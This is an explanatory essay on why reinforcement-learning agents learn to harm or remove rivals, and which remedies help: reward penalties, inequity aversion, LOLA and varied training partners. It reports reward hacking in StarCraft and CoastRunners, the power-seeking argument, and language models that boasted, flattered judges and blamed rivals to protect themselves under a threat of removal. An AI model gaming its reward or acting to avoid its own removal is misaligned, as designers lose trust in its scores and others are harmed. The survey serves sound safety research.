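The reward was flawed because it counted damage but not recovery. If the agents had lost 50 points whenever a shield grew back, each cycle would have earned nothing overall. The boat-racing game CoastRunners had a similar flaw. An agent earned points for hitting targets along the course, and the targets reappeared after a while. It circled in a lagoon, hitting the same three targets repeatedly, and scored about 20% more than human players without finishing the race. It also crashed into other boats, but it had no reason to put them out of the race because its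 score didn't depend on where they finished.

An agent's treatment of its rivals depends on whether they keep it from its reward or are themselves a source of reward, not on how hostile the reward sounds. In Gathering, agents were rewarded only for picking apples but still shot each other. StarCraft agents spared enemies they could have killed, even though their reward included points for killing.

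### Winning by leaving the battlefield

The StarCraft researchers also trained agents without the points for damage. Jakob Foerster, one of the researchers, told Dharna and colleagues that the reward went up and the team thought training was going as planned. When they watched the battles, they saw that the agents had learned to run out of the area in which the training software controlled them. StarCraft II's built-in AI, which was fairly good at fighting, then took control of their units.

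This time the score rewarded what the researchers wanted, which was victories. The agents won, but the built-in AI did the fighting for them. Samvelyan and colleagues changed the boundary so that the built-in AI no longer took over. Dharna and colleagues point out that if the researchers had instead penalised the agents for leaving, the case would belong with the cases of flawed scores.

Researchers could have detected the shield exploit from the win rate, which fell as the return rose, but not this one, because the agents really were winning the battles. Rewarding only the final result therefore removes the incentive to collect points along the way, but it doesn't ensure that the agents win as intended.

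Accounts differ on which exploit came first. Dharna and colleagues write that the agents left the battlefield after the designers had patched the shield exploit, while Foerster writes that the agents did so in the first experiments without the extra points.

### Removal as a means to most ends

If agents with such different rewards learn to remove their rivals, perhaps almost any reward would lead to it. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), Steve Omohundro argued more broadly that, unless its designers took precautions, a sufficiently advanced system would tend to protect itself and acquire resources, because both help with nearly every goal. Other agents use resources and can interfere, so removing them may help too.

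*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (Alexander Turner and colleagues, 2021) formalizes part of this argument. It defines power, roughly, as how well an agent could do from a given position, averaged over many possible rewards. It proves that in environments with certain symmetries, most rewards make it best to move towards positions that keep more options open.

For example, an agent might choose between a room with one exit and a room with three, where each of the four exits leads to a different outcome. If a reward ranks the outcomes at random, the room with three exits leads to the best one three times out of four. Most rewards therefore favour that room, although they rank only the outcomes.

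Concluding from this that an agent would remove its rivals requires two further assumptions. The rival must be blocking some of the exits, and the agent must give up less by removing it than those exits are worth. The theorem concerns a single agent that already acts optimally, so it doesn't establish either assumption for agents still learning alongside others.

The game experiments support the argument where both assumptions hold. Agents rewarded for collecting apples, staying out of sight or reaching a finish line all learned to put rivals out of action. In Gathering, they did so more when apples were scarce and a hit kept the rival away for longer. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* mentions power-seeking as a possible result of optimising a learned approximation of the true reward. But the hiders' reward expressed the aim of hide-and-seek directly, and they still learned to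 box in the seekers, so a more accurate reward wouldn't necessarily prevent such behaviour.

The cases where either assumption fails are evidence against a general tendency to remove rivals. In Gathering, even the most patient agents didn't learn to shoot when apples were very plentiful. Humanoid runners, which risked falling in any collision, mostly dodged their opponents. The Stalkers had a reason to keep the Zealots alive.

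A defender of the argument could reply that abundance depends on the agent. In the earlier orchard model, doubling the agents' picking speed made shooting worthwhile, so more capable agents might find fewer things abundant.

That reply works only if the agent always benefits from having more. An agent that needs only ten apples gains nothing from an eleventh, however fast it can pick. Much of the disagreement depends on whether capable systems will have goals that can be satisfied. The experiments can't settle this, because the agents in Gathering earned a point for every apple, without limit.

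The StarCraft result also suggests that an agent may benefit from controlling what a rival can do, and that removing the rival is only one way to do that. The Stalkers did better by keeping the Zealots alive at a distance, just as the hawks in the dominance experiment did better against opponents that had learned to yield.

### Evidence from striking stories

Nearly all of these experiments put agents in competition, so they are a poor sample of the goals an agent might have. Many of the accounts also became known because they were surprising. Lehman and colleagues call their anecdotes a "greatest hits" collection. Dharna and colleagues chose 26 stories, and Krakovna and colleagues had gathered about 60 examples of specification gaming by April 2020. None of these collections includes a count of the projects in which nothing odd happened, so they don't show how common such behavior is.

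The collections can therefore show that something is possible, and often how it came about, but not how common it is. They may also leave out many unsurprising cases of removal, since a program that beats its opponent in the expected way is less interesting to report.

Experiments that compare conditions are less open to this objection, because they also show when the behaviour doesn't appear. The link between scarcity and shooting in Gathering comes from such a comparison, as does the finding that attackers did poorly against ants in Sumo. A collection of striking stories would have left out the Sumo result.

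The second report of the shield exploit is also better evidence than the first. It appears in an appendix to explain why an algorithm that had mastered every other StarCraft scenario did badly in one. It also gives some idea of the exploit's limits. Six of the 14 scenarios that Samvelyan and colleagues list have shielded enemies, but *Off-Policy Correction For Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* reports this failure only in the battle between Stalkers and Zealots. This is probably because Stalkers can stay out of a Zealot's reach, whereas in most of the other battles an enemy left alive can more easily hit back.

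### What "aggression" refers to

Another objection is that words like "aggression" attribute motives to programs that only maximise a score. Leibo and colleagues use "aggressiveness" to mean how often an agent fires, and say that their agents have no internal variables for traits such as trust, which psychologists use to explain human cooperation. In their view, the model covers at most the part of cooperation that comes from habit rather than conscious deliberation.

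One way to check a claim that uses a word like "aggressive" is to replace the word with what was measured. "Agents are more aggressive when apples are scarce" becomes "agents fire more often when apples are scarce", and the finding is the same. No measurement can replace "stressful situations" in the press coverage, so the objection to the wording is valid there. It doesn't change the findings, because a player that has been shot collects no apples whatever the shot is called.

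Saying that an agent "only wants to maximise its score" also wrongly attributes a motive to it. In Gathering, an agent turns towards its rival because training raised its estimate of the reward from turning. If the experimenters stopped training it and then stopped awarding points for apples, it would keep turning and firing as before.

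## Changing the reward, the rules or the training partners

The most direct way to stop agents from harming their rivals is to deduct reward for harm.

### Collision penalties in Gran Turismo

Gran Turismo Sophy is a racing agent that Sony AI built to compete with the best human players of a PlayStation driving game. *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning* (Wurman, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) describes how the agent was rewarded, mainly for distance covered along the track, with deductions for leaving the track or hitting a wall. An agent with only this reward had no reason to hit other cars and little reason to win. It learned to follow a fast opponent and collect its reward without risking a crash.

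The researchers therefore added a bonus for gaining ground on nearby opponents and an equal penalty for losing it. Because the two were equal, an agent that repeatedly dropped back and overtook the same car would earn nothing overall, which prevented an exploit like the one with shields in StarCraft.

This bonus is a relative reward, so it also gives the agent a reason to disrupt its opponents. Suppose an opponent is 10 metres ahead, spins, and ends up 20 metres behind. The agent earns the bonus for gaining 30 metres, as it would for a clean overtake. Even a small bump at the wrong moment can make a driver lose control and spin.

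Racing has rules against this, but they are ambiguous. Human judges, called stewards, accept a little accidental contact and decide on penalties based on the context, including how the contact affected the cars. The agent received only a signal from the game that contact had occurred, with no indication of whether it deserved a penalty.

Wurman and colleagues first tried to calculate blame from the circumstances of each collision. As they modelled blame more accurately, stewards and test drivers judged the resulting agents much too aggressive, possibly because any formula for blame excuses some collisions, and an agent that trains for thousands of hours is likely to find them.

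For the final races, the researchers penalised the agent for every collision, whoever caused it. They added a penalty for hitting a car from behind, which grew with the square of the difference in speed, so a bump at a difference of 20 km/h drew four times the penalty of one at 10 km/h. On the fastest track, Sarthe, raising the penalty for all collisions made the agent "very timid", so they instead added a further penalty for collisions that looked unsporting, such as sideswiping a car on a straight. On bends, this extra penalty applied to any collision unless an opponent had run into the agent from behind. This brought back a rough judgement of blame, but one that could only add to the basic penalty.

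When they removed parts of these penalties, the agent became notably more aggressive, and stewards and test drivers found it much too unsportsmanlike.

Four copies of the agent raced as a team against four of the world's best players on 2 July 2021 and lost 86 points to 70. They won the rematch on 21 October 104 to 52. Between the two events, the researchers enlarged the network, changed some rewards, and improved the training and the practice opponents, so the results don't isolate the effect of the collision penalties. The second result does show that an agent penalized for every collision can win at this level.

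The agents still hit other cars. At Sarthe in October, the four copies received two penalties for excessive contact, while the human drivers received one penalty and two warnings. The agents' restraint also came partly from the reward and partly from how people selected the policies. Training produced thousands of slightly different policies, and a committee picked the ones that seemed both competitive and well behaved, then had test drivers race against them.

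### Rewarding agents for equal scores

A collision penalty covers one harmful act. A designer can instead make the reward depend on how the agents' scores compare, whatever caused the difference. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, did this with a formula from the economists Fehr and Schmidt. If agent i scores rᵢ in a group of N, its adjusted reward is

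Uᵢ = rᵢ − α/(N − 1) · Σ max(rⱼ − rᵢ, 0) − β/(N − 1) · Σ max(rᵢ − rⱼ, 0)

where each sum runs over the other agents. The term with α deducts reward when others are ahead, and the term with β deducts reward when the agent itself is ahead. Hughes and colleagues compare these to envy and guilt. The words are convenient labels for the two terms, and nothing in the experiment depends on agents having feelings.

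The orchard model from earlier shows how much guilt it takes to make shooting worse than peace. In the poor orchard, two peaceful agents pick 3 apples each in 30 steps, while an agent that shoots its rival picks 5 and leaves it with 1. The shooter is 4 apples ahead, so its adjusted reward is 5 − 4β, which is less than 3 only if β is above 0.5. In the orchard with s = 0.8, peaceful agents pick 12 each, while a shooter picks 12.5 and its rival picks 2.5. The shooter's adjusted reward is then 12.5 − 10β, which is less than 12 if β is above 0.05.

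Guilt is therefore best at preventing attacks that do a lot of damage for a small gain. With two agents and a β of 0.5, the adjusted reward of the agent that is ahead equals the average of the two scores, so harming the rival increases that reward only if it raises their combined score.

Envy has the opposite effect. Hughes and colleagues got their strongest results with an α of 5 and a β of 0.05. With two agents at that α, the trailing agent's adjusted reward is 6 times its own score minus 5 times its rival's, which is close to the zero-sum reward discussed earlier. The trailing agent benefits from giving up one apple if its rival loses more than 1.2 apples as a result and stays ahead.

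In a small test, the researchers put two agents in separate rooms, one with twice as many apples as the other. The agent in the poorer room could press a button that removed all the uncollected apples from the richer one, but pressing it brought that agent no apples. Agents rewarded only for their own apples didn't press the button, but envious agents did. In similar tests where the better-off agent could give apples away, guilty agents gave significantly more often than ordinary ones.

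### Fines in Harvest and Cleanup

In a longer game, agents collect apples at different moments, so comparing their rewards at a single step wouldn't be very useful. Hughes and colleagues instead compared running totals of each agent's reward, which fade over time. If the total keeps 90% of its value at each step, an apple counts as 1 when an agent collects it, 0.9 a step later and 0.81 the step after that. Every agent could see every other agent's total, which may not be possible outside a simulation.

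They tested groups of five in two games. Harvest is a version of the commons game, where a patch that agents pick bare never regrows. In Cleanup, apples grow in a field only if an agent clears waste from the water supply elsewhere. Clearing waste earns nothing, so each agent does better by staying in the field while others clean.

Hughes and colleagues replaced the time-out beam of the original commons game with one that imposed a fine. A hit took 50 points from the target and 1 from the attacker, and the target stayed in the game. Agents could still hurt each other, but doing so no longer left more apples for the attacker.

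| Group | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agents | Failed to cooperate | Failed to cooperate |
| Guilty agents | Large improvement; two of the five regularly cleaned | Small improvement |
| Envious agents | No improvement | Large improvement, even with only one envious agent |

In Harvest, an agent that picks too much pulls ahead of the others straight away, which gives an envious agent a reason to fine it just after the overpicking. Agents learn to hold back much more easily from an immediate fine than from the patch dying hundreds of steps later. When the researchers delayed the envy signal, effective policing no longer developed. Guilt helps less in Harvest because it depends on the exact arrangement of apples, which changes quickly, so it is an unreliable guide to when an agent should hold back.

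In Cleanup, a guilty agent can reduce its deduction most quickly by clearing waste, because this gives the others more apples. A fine can discourage an agent from staying in the field, but it doesn't make cleaning more attractive.

Both solutions have drawbacks. Each successful fine destroys 51 points, the reward for 51 apples, and Hughes and colleagues report that their Harvest agents lost huge numbers of points this way. Guilty agents avoid that waste, but a selfish agent can exploit them by collecting apples while they clean. Guilt therefore produced cooperation only when nearly every agent in the group had the same adjusted reward.

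### Learning with the opponent's learning in mind

Other researchers kept the reward the same and changed how agents learn from it. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) introduced LOLA, a method in which an agent also accounts for how its policy will change what its opponent learns next.

Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the adjustable numbers in the two agents' policies, and let V₁ be the first agent's expected return. An ordinary learner changes θ₁ to increase V₁(θ₁, θ₂). A LOLA agent changes θ₁ to increase

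V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂)

where Δθ₂ is the change the opponent will make if it takes one ordinary learning step. Since Δθ₂ depends on the payoffs the opponent gets, and these depend on θ₁, the agent can influence it. The method adds a term to the usual update that combines two quantities: how much the first agent would gain from a change in the opponent's policy, and how much its own policy affects the direction of that change.

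Suppose Red plays tit-for-tat in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, copying whatever Blue did in the previous round. Blue now earns more by cooperating, so it learns to cooperate more, which raises Red's return too. An ordinary learner would miss this benefit because it comes from Blue's later learning, not its present policy.

Foerster and colleagues tested LOLA on a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which two cooperators get −1 each per round, two defectors get −2 each, and a lone defector gets 0 while its victim gets −3. Two ordinary learners averaged −1.98, so they almost always ended up defecting. Two LOLA agents averaged −1.06. Their behaviour matched tit-for-tat 81% of the time, compared with 21% for ordinary learners.

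Against tit-for-tat, an agent that defects once gains 1 point immediately and loses 2 points in the next round. The researchers used a discount factor of 0.96, so the later loss counts as 1.92 and defecting lowers the agent's total discounted reward. Defecting would raise that total if the discount factor were below 0.5, however well the agents modeled each other's learning.

The researchers also tested neural-network agents in a game where a red agent and a blue agent move around a grid collecting coins. An agent earns 1 point for any coin, but if it takes a coin of the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2. Ordinary learners took coins of both colours indiscriminately, so as a pair they gained nothing overall. About 80% of the coins that LOLA agents took were their own colour, giving the pair an average gain of 0.6 points per coin.

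In that test, each agent had access to the exact numbers in the other's network. When LOLA agents had to estimate their opponent's policy from its behaviour, the share of coins in their own colour fell to about 60%, and the pair's gain fell to about 0.2 points per coin. This seriously limits larger uses, since competitors rarely share their networks. The formula extends to any number of agents, but these experiments had only two. A more elaborate version, which assumes that the opponent is also a LOLA agent, requires calculations that are usually too noisy for the sampling methods that large networks need.

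LOLA agents also don't cooperate out of concern for the other side. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a LOLA agent averaged −1.28 against an ordinary learner, which averaged −1.54. Foerster and colleagues found that a more elaborate version of LOLA gained nothing against a LOLA agent, but they expected that an attacker searching more widely might find a way to exploit it. A similar concern later led researchers to search for adversarial policies.

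Neither of these games lets an agent remove its rival. Removal could weaken the method, because tit-for-tat works only if the victim can respond, and a player removed for good in Melting Pot's Territory games can't respond.

### Practising with different partners

An agent's treatment of its rivals also depends on the opponents it trained against. Copies of Gran Turismo Sophy all brake at nearly the same point before a corner, while a human driver may brake a fraction of a second earlier. An agent that had raced only against copies of itself could then run into the car ahead. Wurman and colleagues therefore trained it against a mix of agents from earlier experiments and the game's own, slower drivers.

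The agents' aggression and skill depended on their training opponents, not only on the reward. Agents that trained only against the game's built-in drivers became too aggressive, and agents that trained against an aggressive opponent became less competitive.

Researchers can use Melting Pot to test for such problems. Each test combines a "substrate", meaning the map and rules of a game, with a "background population" of players trained beforehand. Researchers may train their agents on the substrate as much as they like, but the agents meet the background players only in the test and can't learn during it. The agents under test are the majority in "resident" tests and the minority in "visitor" tests. Leibo and colleagues compare this to a company building self-driving cars, which doesn't know whether its cars will be rare or most of the traffic.

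The original collection had 21 games and about 85 tests. Leibo and colleagues trained agents with three learning algorithms, for a billion steps each. In the games that weren't zero-sum, they also trained a "prosocial" version of each algorithm, in which all players shared rewards equally. Sharing seems a natural way to stop agents from harming each other, because an agent that hurts a rival loses part of what the rival loses.

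Overall, the prosocial agents did worse than the selfish ones. In the Melting Pot version of Stag Hunt, two of the three prosocial algorithms scored about as well in training as their selfish counterparts, but scored much closer to the level of random play when they met unfamiliar players. Leibo and colleagues explain that these agents had learned only to cooperate, so players that defected could exploit them.

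Training improves a skill only if the skill affects the return. In a group where nobody defects, a policy that watches for defectors and avoids them earns the same return as one that trusts everyone, or slightly less because it spends time on caution. An agent can therefore reach an excellent training score without learning to defend itself.

Prosocial training also makes it hard for agents to learn which actions helped, because they all share the reward and an agent that does nothing is still rewarded for the others' work. Some of the low scores probably come from this rather than from exploitation. But in Melting Pot's version of Cleanup, only prosocial agents did significantly better than random. The background players also scored higher, on average, when their visitors were prosocial, so people might prefer to share a world with such agents even when the agents do badly.

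A designer could teach prosocial agents to defend themselves by training them alongside some aggressors. The aggressors would have to be varied, though, because practising against known ring attacks didn't protect the Go program KataGo from new ones.

### A threat of removal in debates between language models

A designer can change language models' incentives by changing the prompt. In *The Hunger Game Debate*, Ma, Ma and colleagues (2025) had groups of that year's leading models work on a task over several rounds, with each model seeing the others' earlier proposals. In some debates, they also told the models in the prompt that the game was zero-sum, that only one could win, and that the loser would "be removed from the platform".

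Another language model then graded each answer for exaggerated claims about one's own work, inflammatory language, attacks on the others, and flattery. The researchers combined these grades into an "over-competition" score, where higher is worse. The table gives the results for groups of four models. The fair judge is a separate model that commented on the quality of every proposal after each round.

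| Task | Ordinary debate | With the threat | With the threat and a fair judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult factual questions | 0.07 | 0.19 | 0.08 |
| Research proposals | 0.25 | 1.15 | 0.55 |
| Persuasive essays | 0.27 | 1.18 | 0.71 |

The threat had the largest effect on tasks without a single right answer. It also lowered the persuasive essays' score for factual accuracy from 0.50 to 0.26 and made models drift more often from the topic to arguing about each other's proposals. The judge brought factual accuracy back up to 0.36.

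On the difficult questions, however, the judge made the answers worse. The models answered 24% correctly in ordinary debates, 20% with the threat and 10% with both the threat and the judge. Ma and colleagues suggest that the judge's comments led the models to agree sooner and discouraged the guesses that are sometimes necessary in a hard search.

A judge also has to be fair to help much. When the researchers used one that favoured particular models regardless of their answers, the models flattered it more. In another version, the models voted on which proposal was worst. This also reduced over-competition in the debate, but as the votes eliminated models over the rounds, those remaining gave more aggressive reasons for their votes and more often blamed a rival to protect themselves.

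The experiment can't show how much of the change came from the threat of removal, because the same prompt also described the debate as zero-sum with a single winner. A prompt with one winner and no removal would help separate the two effects. The scores measure hostile language, and a model that boasts or insults its rivals hasn't necessarily become more likely to disable them.

### Removing the incentive or blocking one route

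One way to compare these remedies is to imagine that a rival drops out for an unrelated reason. If the agent's return then rises, the agent still has an incentive to remove the rival by any method the remedy doesn't cover.

Collision penalties block only one way for a Gran Turismo agent to gain at an opponent's expense. The agent still gains when an opponent spins off the track unaided, and Wurman and colleagues' agents learned to block opponents and disturb the airflow that helps a following car, neither of which requires contact. Drivers consider these tactics fair, so the designers had no reason to prevent them. Similarly, the outer walls and penalty in hide-and-seek stopped hiders from running away with a wall, but hiders still benefited from any other way of staying out of the seekers' sight.

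Guilt and shared rewards can remove the incentive to eliminate a rival, because they depend on the agents' scores and not on how the agents got them. In the poor orchard, an agent with a β of 0.5 gains nothing from its rival's absence, whether the rival was shot, shut out or never arrived. But this works only if removing the rival doesn't raise the total. In Perolat and colleagues' commons game, time-outs helped a group of overpickers collect more apples, so even an agent rewarded for the group's total could have a reason to shoot, at least until the agents learned to pick less. Envy doesn't remove the incentive, because an envious agent that is behind gains from a rival's losses even when it collects no more apples itself.

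LOLA doesn't change the immediate gain, but it makes the agent account for a later loss. That loss depends on the opponent's response, so the agent may lose little if the opponent is frozen or can be removed for the rest of the game. Practice against aggressors also leaves the reward unchanged, but it can teach a rival to dodge well enough that the beam misses too often to be worth using. The agent still has an incentive to find another method that works.

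The fair judge in the debates didn't change the stakes, since the prompt still said that the loser would be removed. On persuasive essays, over-competition with the judge was still more than twice as high as in ordinary debates. Leaving out the threat worked better than adding the judge on all three tasks and didn't reduce accuracy. Anyone who only wants several models to solve a problem together can leave it out, but a race or a game of Go needs a loser, so its designers can only restrict how the agents compete.
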